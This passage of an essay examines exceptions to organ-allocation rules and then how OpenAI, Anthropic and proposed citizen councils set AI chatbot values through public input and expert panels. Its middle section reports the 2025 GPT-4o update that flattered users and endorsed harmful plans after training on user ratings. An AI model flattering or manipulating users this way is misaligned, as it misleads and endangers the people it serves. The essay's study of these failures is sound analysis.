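Becker's Hospital Review reports that regulators had known about the increase since 2022. An oversight committee reviewed individual cases and closed more than 99.5% of them without action, often accepting that the organ would otherwise have been wasted.

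In February 2025 HRSA, the federal agency in charge, ordered a detailed plan to stop improper skipping. That August its parent department opened a public dashboard that shows the rate of skipping at each procurement organisation, according to FedScoop's *HHS launches public dashboard for organ donations occurring out of order*. HRSA later replaced the monthly review of individual cases with automated reports on each organisation's record. It said in its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* that the monthly review had not led to meaningful action.

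By April 2026, according to the OPTN (2026), early data showed less skipping than in 2025. A working group had defined what counts as an offer and proposed requiring an electronic record of each one. Until then, the network had consistently tracked only organs that were eventually transplanted. The board was scheduled to hear a presentation on the offer policy in August, before a planned vote on releasing it for public comment in September. The policy, a central part of the solution, had therefore not taken effect two years after HRSA and the network began working on the problem.

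The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, criticised the health department for having no detailed plans to fix weaknesses in the system, including inequitable allocation. The department did move in August 2026 to remove the organisation that serves Kentucky, but HRSA attributes this to persistent patient safety failures and does not mention skipped patients.

### Recording the reason

A better form would have coordinators state which fact was wrong or what the rule left out, with a separate box for objections to the rule itself. A reviewer can check a reason like "the airport at the patient's city is closed" the next day, but can't check "operational". The OPTN has already said it will require a written justification whenever a coordinator enters "other", though a coordinator could avoid this by choosing "operational" unless that code requires one too.

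People who know which reasons are accepted will be tempted to give one even when it isn't their real reason. For example, a doctor who wants to help a young father might write that an older patient seemed too frail for surgery. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of explanations against the medical records and look at the decisions as a group.

### Looking for patterns

The oversight committee's record suggests why reviewing one case at a time fails. An organisation can give a plausible reason for skipping almost any patient. But suppose most organisations skip patients for 5 of every 100 kidneys, while one with similar donors does so for 30. Chance would be very unlikely to produce that difference, even if all 30 reasons sound plausible.

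It also matters which hospitals benefit from overrides. Closed airports and mistaken blood tests don't tend to favour one hospital, so overrides that correct factual errors should benefit different hospitals from month to month. If most of the redirected organs go to the same hospital, somebody's preferences are probably involved. The same check could have shown court officials that judges were overriding lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

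Organisations often handle too few cases for this to work month by month. HRSA also keeps the full reports on individual organisations private because readers could work out whose case was whose. In its example, an organisation might transplant only one liver in a month. Pooling a year's cases would help with both problems.

Publishing the totals pressures people to follow the rule, but they may do so even when they should override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendant misconduct hardly changed. Organ coordinators who watch their dashboard figures might similarly stop making justified exceptions, such as the one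 for the blizzard. An audit should therefore also look for organs wasted because someone followed the list too rigidly.

### Asking a second person

The Allegheny screeners kept overriding wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval need not suppress useful overrides. It could be most valuable when a professional claims that the rule omits something, because a colleague may know that the people who wrote the rule considered that feature and rejected it. But if both work for the same hospital, they may share an interest in getting the organ, so a reviewer from another region would be more independent.

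Time is short once surgeons have removed an organ, so the reviewer would need to be on call and answer within minutes. If the reviewer can't answer in time, the coordinator could act alone and explain the decision afterwards.

### When an exception keeps recurring

If coordinators skip patients for the same good reason every week, whoever writes the rule should add that reason to it. The American network is trying to do this with a separate route for kidneys that are likely to be hard to place. In September 2025 its board also extended an arrangement for testing such routes to the end of 2026. Each test needs the board's approval and a time limit, and must appear on the network's website (OPTN, 2025). Patients can then see the exception before it affects them, which they can't do when a coordinator improvises one.

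The exception is hard to define. In November 2026 the federal agency that certifies organ procurement organisations dropped a proposed definition of a "medically complex" organ, partly because there was no consensus on the term's meaning, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). Without a clear boundary, coordinators could use the faster route for almost any kidney.

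Doctors can estimate which kidneys are likely to go to waste, but it is a value judgment how high that risk must be before coordinators may pass over a patient on the list. Suppose coordinators could place 80 of 100 doubtful kidneys by following the list and 85 by using the faster route. Five more people would get a transplant, but up to 80 others would lose a kidney to someone below them. Officials could ask patients and the public to make that choice, as researchers asked them to choose between patients.

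Changing a rule to fit common exceptions can also reward people for breaking it. For example, the network's board gave more weight to placing lungs nearby after a rise in skipping. To keep coordinators from changing the rule by breaking it, a board could count an exception as evidence for a change only when a reviewer has confirmed the reason for it.

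## How AI companies divide the work between users, the public and experts

A transplant network follows one set of rules at a time, and a regulator can order it to explain why coordinators skipped a patient. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude raise the same dispute about values on almost every subject and in many countries at once. The companies that build them mostly write their own rules. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

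Some disagreements about how chatbots should behave need no common rule, because different users can have chatbots that behave differently. Organ allocation does not allow this, since two patients cannot both receive the same kidney.

### What users can change for themselves

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or business customer can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Users can usually get the chatbot to insult them, for example, but not to help them make a bomb. OpenAI says it keeps the hard rules few because it values people's autonomy. It says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

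This leaves many value judgments to the person they affect most, which seems right for matters such as tone. It works less well for requests that affect somebody else. If a man wants a letter that plays on his neighbour's insecurities to change the neighbour's vote, his preference isn't enough to settle whether the chatbot should write it. Someone also has to choose the defaults, which matter a great deal because many users will never change them.

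OpenAI doesn't expect more capable models to remove the problem. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values.

### Users who liked being flattered

Companies also learn from users indirectly, by recording which answers they like, but this can go badly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

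OpenAI published an account of the mistake on 2 May. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests also looked good. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to a model at length before release, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they had not identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

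The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals. The company thought this had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. A rating shows whether a user liked an answer when he read it, and he may very much like an answer that praises his plan to stop taking his medicine.

The episode supports listening to experts because the testers noticed a change in behaviour that the company's measurements missed, not because they were better judges of right and wrong. The users who tried the update did not decide that a chatbot should flatter people, since nobody had asked them. Managers at OpenAI decided how much each kind of evidence should count. The company said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test results were good.

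### What people ask for in their own words

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people say they want from AI rather than which of its answers they pick. They analysed 1,500 short statements from an existing survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who had imagined giving an AI model a set of principles to follow.

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by truth. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought chatbots suppressed. A developer who adopted "be truthful" as the public's rule would still have to decide whether to answer a question about vaccines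 with the medical consensus or give its critics equal space.

Respondents disagreed about other requests. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and 22 had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what it may say, 106 supported them and 38 opposed them. A company could handle the first disagreement with a setting, as some respondents suggested when they wrote that a chatbot should never sound human unless the user asks. A setting would work less well for limits that protect people other than the user.

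People gave these answers quickly, as they did when naming the patient features that came to mind in the kidney survey, so not mentioning a value doesn't show that a person rejects it. The two people who sorted the answers into categories also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 of the survey participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show how training a model on people's choices could make it less truthful even though its users are asking for truth.

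### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic made the best-known early attempt to ask the public for principles. Its usual method, constitutional AI, trains a model to follow written principles such as "choose the less harmful response". In a summary titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company acknowledged that a few developers set the values of AI models and that the public had little opportunity to contribute.

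In 2023 Anthropic worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to let members of the public write the principles. Its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the participants as about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per statement.

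Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. Anthropic then favoured statements with support in every group. The measure it used multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so that low support in one group pulls the whole score down. Suppose 80% of participants belong to group A and 20% to group B:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants | Product of the two groups |
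|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first statement would win a simple vote, but the second wins under this measure. Compared with averaging, the measure protects a minority much better from rules it dislikes, but it doesn't help a minority get a rule that the majority dislikes. A statement with 30% support in group A and 90% in group B also scores only 0.27. The method therefore favours principles that few people oppose and tends to leave out the questions on which the groups differ.

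Staff also removed statements they considered hateful, meaningless, irrelevant or impossible to implement, merged similar ones, and rewrote the rest as instructions for training. They had to judge what counted as hateful, just as someone must judge what counts as prejudice when screening for it.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half of the ideas in the public's constitution and the company's own overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

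Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The two did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model was more likely to recast the question in positive terms, and Anthropic's was more likely to refuse. These results show that a company can build a usable model from lay people's principles, but they don't show that participants would have liked its answers.

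A thousand people proposed and voted on a whole constitution, and Anthropic chose which part to use. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution.

### A thousand people compare answers

OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write principles. It had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, which describes a larger effort to compare public opinion with its rules and change the rules where the two differed.

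About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each saw 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people's values differ. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how a chatbot should respond, and GPT-4o had written the fourth.

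Participants never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI checked whether they agreed with it by having another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with this model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about what a chatbot may say: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

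The average could hide serious disagreement. If people agree with the rules 85% of the time on 90 easy requests and 35% of the time on 10 contested ones, the average is still 80%. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Model Spec, which leaves much open. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences. It may have agreed with participants partly because it ranked answers as people tend to, rather than because the Model Spec required that ranking.

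OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes, and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' reasons. The researcher worked out that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read a million people's explanations. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised their own views in them.

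### What OpenAI adopted and refused

The company's staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a firm that sells AI services, describes three of the decisions.

| What the change would allow | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or party | Adopted | It makes an existing rule clearer |
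| More political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI had long intended this, but wanted better safeguards first |

The adopted wording appears in the 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). It permits political content for a broad audience "regardless of the political topic", but the earlier rule already permitted general political persuasion. The same edition still restricts erotica to special contexts such as education or medicine. In these three cases, the public's answers changed the wording of a rule but not what the company would allow.

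OpenAI has a good argument for refusing tailored persuasion. Participants ranked four answers for one conversation at a time, and a letter written for one voter may look harmless. The danger comes from a campaign that sends a different letter to each of ten million voters, which participants could not see from a single conversation.

In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he plans to vote for a candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. OpenAI argues that if the chatbot agreed, anyone could get a tailored argument by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate, though refusing a man who wants to be persuaded seems paternalistic. The approved answer offers general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to the father's interests, including what might matter to a parent of young daughters. That comes close to tailoring,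 and a different reviewer could easily have set a different limit.

OpenAI could have explained the danger of mass targeting to participants and asked them again. If most had changed their minds, the company could have claimed their support for the restriction. Otherwise, it might still have been right to refuse, but it would have known it was overruling an informed public rather than just correcting an oversight.

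OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher it is in the company's hierarchy. The ban on targeted political manipulation is at the top, among the rules no user can override. The public therefore has more influence over defaults, which dissatisfied users can often change themselves, than over rules they can't change. One reason is that many of the highest rules protect people outside the conversation. But those people are also members of the public, and a survey of individual preferences doesn't measure what protection they want.

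### From reasons to a short list

Participants had also said what a good answer should contain. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these comments into marking schemes for 986 requests. For each request, a participant rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add others. Language models then removed unclear, irrelevant or contradictory criteria, leaving about 15,000.

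The researchers published a full version and a short one. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, and gives each one a weight of

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average rating of 6, its weight is 6 × 2, or 12. A criterion that a participant added has only that person's rating, so its weight can never exceed 10. The formula reasonably gives more weight to opinions that more people have confirmed. But because the researchers did not show added criteria to other participants, a good idea from a participant could count for less than an ordinary one from the prepared list.

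The short version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. In one request, a manager says women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version includes one criterion that the chatbot should state a clear moral objection and another that it should stay neutral and not scold him. The short version omits both. Under the short version, the chatbot should warn him about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of hiring women, and not encourage men-only job advertisements. Most people could accept that answer, but it doesn't address whether a chatbot should tell a user that he is doing wrong, the question that divided the participants.

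Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. They tested the short and full lists on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. Both versions also matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. The short lists therefore predicted the crowd's choices about as well as the full ones. This supports using them for prediction, but it doesn't show whether minorities lost anything, because a combined ranking mostly follows the majority too.

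OpenAI released the lists as a research tool and stressed that they express participants' views, not its own. A high score doesn't oblige the company to make its models behave that way.

### Doctors who write the marking scheme

OpenAI has given professionals a more direct role in evaluating chatbots' answers about health. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a test made with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging the answers and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. A language model marks a chatbot's answer to each conversation against the criteria written for it.

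Many of these criteria are medical, but their weights also reflect value judgments. A physician might give 8 points for telling a patient to see a doctor and 4 for explaining the options clearly enough that the patient can decide alone. That ratio reflects a judgment about how much a patient's independence should count against caution, and patients might choose a different one. The public participants in CoVal used the same scale from −10 to 10, but OpenAI has not asked them to weight the criteria in HealthBench.

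Clinicians also helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In October 2025 the company reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had written model answers, rated responses and given advice for conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed over 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

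The clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of their ratings. Whether that is high depends on how often they approve of answers in general. Suppose each rating is a yes or no, and two clinicians each approve 80% of answers at random, without reading them. They will both say yes 64% of the time and both say no 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of answers. The real clinicians surely read the answers, but the raw percentage doesn't show how much of their agreement came from shared standards.

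Some of the disagreement is probably about values. Two psychiatrists may agree on the danger to a lonely user who talks to ChatGPT every night, but disagree about whether the chatbot should discourage him or respect his choice. More clinical training won't necessarily settle that. People who have lived through such crises could have useful views, but OpenAI described the panel as one of clinicians.

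OpenAI used this panel of clinicians as advisers. They judged whether answers were safe, while OpenAI decided which subjects to work on, how to train the model on their judgments, and when the result was good enough to release.

### The constitution of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, replacing a list of short principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons. The theory is that a model will handle unforeseen cases better if it understands those reasons. The new constitution also contains a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

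Anthropic said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude while writing the document. It expected to keep consulting specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. It did not announce another vote like the one in 2023, so the public's role in writing the company's rules shrank, although the 2023 experiment had produced a model that worked about as well.

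This change has some merit, because a thousand people voting on single sentences can't easily produce a long, coherent explanation of how honesty, safety and helpfulness fit together, and a philosopher can point out a contradiction that a vote wouldn't reveal. But outside experts had no more power than the earlier voters, since Anthropic could accept or ignore their comments. Approval from the earlier Claude models it consulted is also weak evidence that the principles are right, because Anthropic had trained those models on its own principles.

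The last step of OpenAI's process is similar. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of employees have written parts of it, and that a broad group from research, safety, legal and other departments approves the final text. It also says that colleagues often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. But people who chose to work for the same AI company may agree more easily than the people who use its products.

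### Citizens who choose from a list

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes taking part of this decision away from the companies. A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models. The federal government would then buy AI only from developers that trained their models on one of the three.

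The council would select from constitutions proposed by AI companies, research organisations, universities and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that tests AI models, would check each proposal for missing parts and undue risks. It would also study how models behave under each constitution, and could call the council together if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the three selected constitutions.

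This division of work gives each group a task that suits it. Citizens who couldn't write a technical document can still compare finished ones, especially after three months of preparation. Specialists can warn them if a constitution produces a model that helps people make weapons. Having three winners also leaves room for disagreement, which a single national rule would not.

Whether minorities are protected depends on how the council votes. Suppose it is choosing three constitutions, and 60 members share one outlook while 40 share another. If everyone has three votes and the most popular constitutions win, the 60 can choose all three. If everyone has one vote, the 40 can guarantee themselves one of the three by all voting for the same one. Even then, developers choose which of the winning constitutions to use, and if they all pick the same one, the other two will have no effect.

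The experts would also have more influence than their advisory title suggests. Frazier says that CAISI would not choose constitutions, but he wants it to make sure none poses undue risks. If the agency can keep a risky proposal off the list, it has a veto, and deciding which risks are undue is partly a value judgment. CAISI would have less control over the choice if it published its objections but left every complete proposal on the list. AI experts from government and industry would also prepare the training materials, and a council that had learned about AI mainly from the companies might find the companies' own constitutions the most sensible. Letting critics write some of the materials would reduce this bias.

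Companies could refuse to take part, but they would give up federal contracts. Frazier doubts that many would refuse, and expects large firms and other customers to prefer approved models too. If he is right, the council could reject a developer's constitution and the rejection would cost the developer money. No participant in the companies' own exercises has had that power.

### Public values and expert methods

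Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, published two days after Frazier's article, argues more broadly that the public should set values and priorities and experts should work out how to achieve them. Rose works at IBM and previously helped run large public consultations at Meta with a Stanford University laboratory. He thinks that Americans distrust both AI and the institutions in charge of it, and that many early consultations did not matter because organisations treated them as an optional extra, separate from their decisions.

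He cites Taiwan as evidence that participation restores trust. Trust in government there rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, while officials introduced digital consultation. But a lot else happened in those six years, including a change of government and an early success against COVID-19, so we can't tell from the figures how much the consultations contributed.

Rose's division faces the usual difficulty of separating facts from values. OpenAI's participants supported erotica for adults, and the company said it agreed in principle but needed better safeguards. Rose would leave the safeguards to experts, but someone has to decide how reliable an age check must be before the company goes ahead. If experts may wait until they are satisfied, they can postpone a public decision indefinitely without opposing it. The public would have to choose an acceptable error rate, or at least a deadline,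 for its decision to have much effect.

Rose mentions a council like Frazier's as a possible next step from public input to public oversight. That step matters more than how many people a company consults, because OpenAI could survey a million people and still adopt only the changes its staff like.

### Who may report a fault

Any of these arrangements also needs someone to check whether a model follows its rules. In Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*, a report on a panel discussion, Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face warns against giving that job only to approved panels or experts. If society let only 20 organisations evaluate models, he argues, it would lose insights that none of them had thought to look for. He wants ordinary people to be able to report problems, and suggests that the government could free companies from liability if they fixed a reported problem within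 60 days.

His warning is about who tests AI systems, not who chooses their values, but it applies to Frazier's plan because one federal agency would do much of the testing. The sycophancy episode partly supports him. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, but users complained about it within days of the update's release. Other users had liked the same version before its release, however, so an open reporting system would need someone to compare complaints with praise and decide which revealed a fault.

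OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. If ChatGPT writes a letter that exploits a neighbour's fears, a user can point to the rule it broke, and engineers can try to fix the model within 60 days. If it refuses a voter's request for a political argument tailored to them, it is working as OpenAI intended. A user who thinks the rule itself is wrong can tell the company, but cannot make it hold another vote.
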